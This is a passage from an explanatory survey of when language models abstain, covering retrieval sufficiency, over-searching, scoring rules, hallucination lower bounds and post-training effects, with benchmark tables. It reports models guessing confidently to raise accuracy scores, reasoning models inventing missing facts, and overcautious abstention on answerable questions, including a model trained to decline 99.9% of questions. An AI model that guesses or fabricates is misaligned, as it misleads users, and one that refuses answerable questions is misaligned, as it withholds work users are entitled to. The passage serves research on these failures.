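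### What models do when the context is insufficient

The researchers also had five models answer the 115 hand-labelled questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52. The table shows the percentage of each group that each model answered correctly, declined or answered wrongly.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
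|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

All five models abstained far more often when the passages were insufficient, but they still answered between 27% and 50% of the questions with insufficient passages. For every model except GPT-4o, most of those answers were wrong. Better search would not remove all the errors, because four of the five models gave wrong answers to more than 12% of the questions even when the passages were sufficient.

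Joren and colleagues also ran larger tests on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, using the automatic rater to judge whether the context was sufficient. In these tests, abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would have sacrificed many correct answers. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o correctly answered 44% to 61% of the questions with insufficient context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 41% to 50%. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model combined the passages with its own knowledge. For one question about an actress's role in the television series *Married... with Children*, the passages listed the actresses in another work, and the model had to supply the role from memory. Under the passage-only policy, such an answer would count as unsupported, although it is correct.

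The study also suggests that retrieved text can make models too willing to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question when given no passages, but on only 18.6% when given them. Much of that change was desirable, because the passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. More worryingly, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the study's researchers, reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the passages, because the lower figure covers all the questions, while the higher one covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder.

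### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues combined insufficient context and low confidence because neither is a good enough reason to abstain by itself. FLAMe labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. The answering model's confidence is either a probability it states with its answer or, for open models, P(True), which comes from the model judging its own sampled answers. A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, uses both signals to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. The system abstains if that chance is too high.

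The sufficiency label in effect changes how confident the model has to be. Suppose the trained formula were

ln (p ÷ (1 − p)) = −2 + 4 × confidence + 1 if the context is sufficient

where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. (These weights are invented.) A system that requires *p* to be at least 0.8 would answer at a confidence of 0.60 or more with sufficient context, but would need about 0.85 without it. Unlike Wagner's two thresholds, this rule never rejects a question for insufficient context alone, so it can keep many of the answers that come partly from memory.

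On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than five percentage points at about 70% coverage, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma, the gain was over ten points at the strictest thresholds. On MuSiQue, the label made no difference for Gemma and had a weight of zero in the regression. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so it often failed even when the passages contained the answer.

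All the questions in these experiments have answers, so the method's gains come from preventing wrong answers after a poor search (W cases, judged by what is known in the world). These gains are not evidence of how the method handles questions that nobody can answer.

### Searching again

A system can also search again when the retrieved passages are insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. A checking component compares the retrieved text and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and requests a new search for it. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the system might search the records again for "rashes". The system correctly answered 90.1% of the questions in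 FramesQA, a test that requires combining several facts.

Such persistence helps only if the answer exists. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them answerable and half unanswerable given what is known in the world. The unanswerable questions ask about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contain false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a needed detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Each model answered the questions without search and then with up to ten searches per question.

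Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from a reported 54.7% to 47.7%, although the nine individual results before search average 53.6%. The paper gives these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% improvement and a 12.8% decline.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the decline. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Searching therefore harmed a typical model only slightly, at least at this search limit. When the researchers varied the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but abstention on unanswerable ones kept getting worse.

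Xie and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that documents mostly record what is known and rarely state that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question was unanswerable. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, compared with 16% to 20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. These groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how obvious it was from the wording that a question was unanswerable.

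The researchers tried four remedies on six of the models. The last column measures resource use as the number of tokens generated, plus a quarter of the tokens read, plus 500 for each search.

| Remedy | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Telling the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
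| Showing it examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Having it judge answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Adding documents that point out unanswerable questions | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The prompts helped much more than the extra documents, which may have ranked too low in the search results or been outnumbered by others. Whether a prompt is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If 100 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the examples would lead to about 13 more justified abstentions and about 16 fewer correct answers.

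### When one search helps and more searches hurt

Thakur and colleagues found a different pattern in October 2026. They built a search collection from *Minecraft* wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, then generated 700 questions that these pages answer and 300 about features documented only after that date. The models could use both the passages and what they had learned in training. To check whether any model could already answer the 300 questions, the researchers asked them without retrieval. The best model scored 19.8%, which the researchers attribute to guesses based on older parts of the game.

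The results are averages over 27 models, 13 of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| Retrieval | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Denying that the item or feature exists | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches, if the model requests them | 46.4% | 17.5% | 69.3% |

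The middle column covers replies such as Qwen3 32B's, which stated that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had an old copy of the wiki, which does not show what has been added since.

A single search more than tripled correct abstention, whereas search slightly reduced it in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, probably because the questions were different. A model can often tell from the wording alone that nobody knows who won a future World Cup, so search results can only distract it. A question about copper horse armour looks ordinary, and a model has little reason to doubt it until it sees a list of horse armour that doesn't include copper.

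According to both studies, extra searching can do harm. In *DeclineCraft*, further searches lowered correct abstention by ten points and raised accuracy by less than one point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention, so the experiment can't separate the effect of searching again from the effect of having more text.

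Larger models answered more accurately but were no better at abstaining. With one search, Gemini 3 Flash declined 71.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.1% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B declined 83.3% and attempted 95.7%, while Qwen3.5 27B with extended reasoning declined only 15.6% of the unanswerable questions. The study did not include the leading companies' largest models.

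Training that rewards only exact matches on answerable questions can make a search system worse at abstaining, because it penalizes a wrong guess no more than an abstention. In *EchoSpec* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to search with such a reward. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on questions whose evidence had been deleted fell from 47% to 3–14%.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a model of the same size with a reward for abstaining that was larger on questions it usually got wrong. Compared with training without this reward, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The size of the reward matters greatly. When they started without example searches and gave every abstention a fixed reward of just 0.05,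 the model learned to decline 99.9% of questions.

### Declining for the right reason

Retrieved text can have faults other than a missing fact. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that leading models answered correctly from sound passages, then used language models to introduce six kinds of flaw:

- an ambiguity
- a contradiction, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million
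- a missing fact
- a false premise in the question
- information at the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts cannot settle

Each flaw came in three strengths. The model was supposed to answer despite the mildest version, but to decline and name the type of flaw for the other two.

Among the leading models, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on single-document questions, at 73.0%. On questions with several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models abstained, because a model that declined for the wrong reason got no credit. On the single-document questions, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it named the right reason only 54.1% of the time. It also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, so its rate of missed refusals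 was low largely because it declined so often overall.

Models tended to misclassify other flaws, especially ambiguity and the wrong level of detail, as missing information. A system that relied on this label would run another search when it should ask the user what they meant.

More recent models also differ in how often they abstain unnecessarily. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions that the passages were sufficient to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude also correctly abstained on every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on one of the conflicting sources.

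Passages that agree on a false answer are harder to guard against. Setiawan (2026) tested small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the study found that an instruction to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. Sufficiency checks also miss these errors, because a passage that clearly states a false answer counts as sufficient. To catch them, a system needs either a second source or correct knowledge stored in the model, and the passage-only policy forbids using the model's knowledge.

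## Scoring rules that make guessing or declining pay

Developers choose between versions of a system partly by comparing benchmark scores, so a method that detects unanswerable questions may never reach users if abstaining lowers those scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is a major reason why language models still hallucinate. In most of the tests below, the models are given no passage and every question has a known answer, so an answer counts as supported if it is factually correct.

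### Why guessing raises accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a user asks for the birthday of someone the model has no information about, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average and abstaining earns 0.

Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. If a question has a correct answer, at least one possible answer must have a probability above zero, whatever the model believes. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it also covers systems that search for documents, even when the search finds nothing useful.

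Most popular benchmarks for language models work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, including tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and software repair, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing a hallucination may get 5 or 6.

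Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, also reports calibration error. This does not measure hallucination either, because a model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

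p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when *p* + *pL* is greater than *L*, or

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

This is Chow's rule with the penalties expressed differently, and the threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example corresponds to a penalty of 4. A benchmark can also score wrong answers as 0 and give partial credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

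The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. In the ten-question example, with a penalty of 3, the model answers the five questions on which its confidence is above 0.75. It gets three right and two wrong, for a total of 3 − 6 = −3, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

### How SQuAD 2.0 differs

SQuAD 2.0 already gives credit for some abstentions. The table compares its scoring rule with the other two, ignoring partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

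| Outcome | Accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 | Error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 0 | 0 | −L |
| Abstention on an answerable question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | – | 0 | −L |
| Abstention on an unanswerable question | – | 1 | 0 |

Compared with abstaining, answering a SQuAD 2.0 question loses one point if the question is unanswerable, but nothing if the question is answerable and the answer is wrong. A threshold tuned on this score can therefore let through answers that are probably wrong.

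An error penalty gives a system a reason to avoid both kinds of error, but a benchmark in which every question has a known answer can measure only W errors.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results for two of the company's models. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

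| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Risk (share of answers given that are wrong) | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini. It answered 51 more questions in every 100, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each error is penalized by more than about 0.04 points, and far higher if the penalty is 1 point. At that penalty, however, both models score below 0, the score of a program that always abstains.

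Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that o4-mini's lead in accuracy over GPT-5-mini came from guessing more often. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. When they told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

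GPT-5-mini's original abstentions were mostly sensible. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so abstaining was better unless errors carried almost no penalty.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the benchmark's scoring rule in each question. They call this an "open rubric", in contrast to a "closed rubric", which the model doesn't see. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares this to exams where candidates are told that they will lose marks for wrong answers, as they once were on the American SAT.

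Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for wrong answers stated to the model because no single level of caution suits every use. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when it is high and a bold one does best when it is low. If it is stated, one model can do well in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because they expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence while many better-known benchmarks reward guessing.

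They tested the idea in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To reduce hallucinations, they used a simple form of repeated sampling in which each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

The researchers scored each model with and without this check. The table gives the average points per question.

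| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
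| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore discard it. The share of wrong answers is the difference between the first two columns, because both score the same replies. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right ones from 71% to 61%.

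A hidden penalty of 1 is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models. Stating the penalty also let the models adapt. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. When told that errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, so the ordinary test had understated how many questions it could answer.

Kalai and colleagues report that, with the rule stated, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, abstaining could earn nothing, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the third column therefore came from choosing between answers, and they do not show that a system can abstain without losing accuracy.

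The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine which version of a system looks better, which supports the argument about incentives. It did not test any change in training, and it does not measure how much of today's hallucination results from developers' use of accuracy benchmarks.

### Overconfidence at higher penalties

The researchers also stated penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero with both penalties, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

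A model that followed the rule correctly would answer only when its expected score was positive and otherwise abstain for 0, so it would be very unlikely to score below zero over thousands of questions. A negative total means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong if the penalty is 3, or more than a tenth if it is 9. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

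Kalai and colleagues (2025) call the ability to follow stated thresholds "behavioral calibration". A researcher can test it by counting right and wrong answers at several penalties. The model doesn't have to state a probability, and the researcher doesn't have to add up the probabilities of differently worded answers, one of the problems semantic entropy addresses.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

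A public leaderboard now uses an error penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy.

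The models have no passages or search tools. The prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't say how much an error costs. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Partly correct answers, such as "25" when the question asks for a figure to one decimal place and the answer is 24.8, count as neither right nor wrong.

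The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This differs from both the share of all questions answered wrongly and the risk.

The table shows how much these measures can differ. For Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, the wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. For the other two models, both the wrong-answer figures and the hallucination rate are calculated from the accuracy and the index. The risk figures are approximate because they ignore partly correct answers.

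| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four because it abstained on most of the questions it could not answer correctly. But it also answered few questions correctly, so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has a high hallucination rate but the lowest risk. Risk is the more useful measure for a user deciding how far to trust an answer.

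When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later took the lead with 33, according to Artificial Analysis. On the company's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra now leads with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost certainly abstains on nearly everything, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

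Much of the improvement seems to have come from greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose by 31 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by about 7. When it failed to answer correctly, the newer model was more likely than the older one to give a wrong answer. The comparison is imperfect because the newer model failed a third of the questions, and these may differ from the larger set that the older model failed.

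The leaderboard's figures appear to predate an update on 7 November 2026. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that, after the update, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, it gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions, which would mean that a model can answer many questions correctly and still abstain on others rather than guess.

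### Objections to error penalties

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a model how serious an error would be. A benchmark that states the penalty for errors tests whether a model can follow a confidence threshold, but for most real questions the model has to choose its own. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. A benchmark could test whether models recognise this difference by setting a suitable penalty for each question without stating it, although people would first have to agree on how serious each error is. Stated penalties are more immediately useful to a developer who builds a system for one purpose and can put the threshold in its standing instructions.

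Heavy abstention also makes a system less useful, and a penalty for wrong answers can hide this. At launch, a program that declined all 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 37, just below the three models with positive scores. Jackson and colleagues note that no model came close to this, as even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always abstained would still score 0.

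A lower penalty also lowers the confidence threshold for answering, in this case from 50% to 33%, so it encourages systems to answer even when they are more likely to be wrong than right. Publishing coverage next to the index would reveal excessive abstention without encouraging such guesses.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also loses information that users would want. One question in the AA-Omniscience grading examples is who first proposed a well-known thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the reply counts as an abstention. A hedged answer like this may be more helpful than a guess or a plain "I don't know", but the scoring doesn't reward it.

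### Does pretraining make hallucination inevitable?

Scoring rules may explain why hallucinations persist, but models already produce them after pretraining, when they have only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on these errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Even with error-free training text, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

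The link between facts the model has seen only once and its error rate comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample occur only once, then about 20% of further birthdays from the same source will belong to people who are not in the sample. The model has no information about those dates, so if it guesses one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

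No training method can avoid this. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that birthdays missing from the training data have no influence on training, so they could just as well be chosen at random after training has finished.

The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ m − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

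Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If *s* is 20%, *N* is one billion and δ is 0, the bound is about 19%. If *N* is one million instead, the bound is about 8%, so the simple version applies to very large training sets.

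In this theorem, δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to its more likely responses and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. It does not depend on the confidence the model states. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when the two totals differ, adjusting the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the text.

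The theorem allows abstention. Suppose 10% of the training examples say "I don't know" and the rest give a date. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it assigns 100% probability to a response that appears in only 10% of the examples. Its δ is 0.9, so the bound falls below zero and does not constrain the model. A model that imitates its training text abstains on about 10% of the questions and invents dates for many of the people it has never read about. Adding some abstentions to the text is therefore not enough, because the model learns how often to abstain without learning which birthdays are missing from its training text.

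The bound also covers only one cause of hallucination. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so *s* is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong. But books and articles usually appear several times too, and models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

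After pretraining, a model no longer has to match the frequencies of its training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can answer very little.

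## How post-training changes a model's willingness to decline

After pretraining, developers train a language model to follow instructions, write replies that people prefer and solve problems. This post-training also changes how often the model declines to answer, in many cases unintentionally. Some researchers now train this behavior directly, with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

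### What AbstentionBench measures

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 language models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The questions cover six reasons to abstain:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended
- the answer is a matter of opinion
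- the context leaves out a necessary fact
- the user's meaning is unclear

Whether a question is answerable depends on a supplied text in SQuAD 2.0 and a few other datasets, and on what is known in the world in the rest. The paper describes more than 35,000 of the questions as unanswerable, but that is probably the total number of questions, because many of the datasets also include answerable ones.

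Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Its instructions are to count a reply as an abstention if the reply expresses clear uncertainty, asks for clarification or corrects a false premise. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues' main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ignores answerable questions, so a program that declined everything would score 100%. They focused on recall because precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, was close to 100% for most models on most datasets.

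A later run of Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark gave less reassuring results. The run, which is part of Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the UK government, used Llama 3.1 8B on a sample of about 2,100 questions. Recall was 65.7%, but precision was only 54.2%, which means the model abstained unnecessarily about 85 times for every 100 justified abstentions.

In the same run, the model abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions. It did better on plainly unknowable questions (91.3%) and worse on questions with false premises (50.0%) and medical questions with the patient's details removed (37.0%). One SQuAD 2.0 passage in the benchmark describes events that the University of Chicago holds in January and May, and is paired with a question about what it holds every February. Qwen 2.5 32B, the model with the highest average recall in the original tests, correctly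 replied that the passage mentions nothing in February.

### Model size and the stages of training

Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues used the Tülu 3 models to separate the effects of different training stages, because the developers released a copy after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model on example replies. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce the better of two replies. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table gives averages over the benchmark.

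| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised recall by ten points at both model sizes. Kirichenko and colleagues highlight a loss of recall from reinforcement learning, but the average loss was only one or two points, which is weak evidence of a real effect given the judge's error rate.

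After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu declined questions with missing context, the group that includes SQuAD 2.0, much less often, though the averages don't show this. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. Tülu may have had an advantage on other questions because its training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's own datasets.

### Reasoning models often supply the missing fact

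Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models from which their developers had trained them.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from it | 80% | 43% |

The average loss of recall was 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as 24%. The relative losses were 30% and 39%. Recall also fell on maths and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

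The models often invented the missing information. In one test, the researchers removed everything from a maths problem except "How many bolts in total does it take?" The s1.1 model wrote in its reasoning that it needed more context, then assumed that an earlier conversation had been about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the final answer. This raised recall but lowered precision, because the models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer.

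The test procedure may have contributed to the drop. The researchers let s1.1 reason for at most 4,000 tokens, then made it continue from the words "Final Answer:", which invite a definite reply. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model tested without this step, had a recall of 66%, similar to that of the ordinary models. The researchers had no version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with.

Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed level on one set of maths problems with missing facts and fell on another. o1's recall showed no clear trend as reasoning effort increased. On science questions, it was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

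A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, helped both ordinary and reasoning models. The instruction was to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question unclear or mistaken requests. Recall rose with little loss of precision, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can correct the underlying problem.

### Newer models

Later work supports the finding about reasoning training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information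 within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem is unsolvable but fail to act on it.

More reasoning effort also reduced abstention in the GPT-5.4 family, according to *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with an image. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 abstained at similar rates. On average, six models from several companies abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

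Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three leading models on AbstentionBench questions.

| Recall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with missing facts | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premises | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Answers that may be out of date | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The scores in the first two rows are not far above the 56.6% and 50.0% that Llama 3.1 8B scored on the same datasets in the Inspect Evals run. Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score in the third row to overconfidence, but the labels may be the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues marked these questions as unanswerable if the answer had changed between October and December 2024. A newer model may have learned the later answer, in which case it should not abstain.

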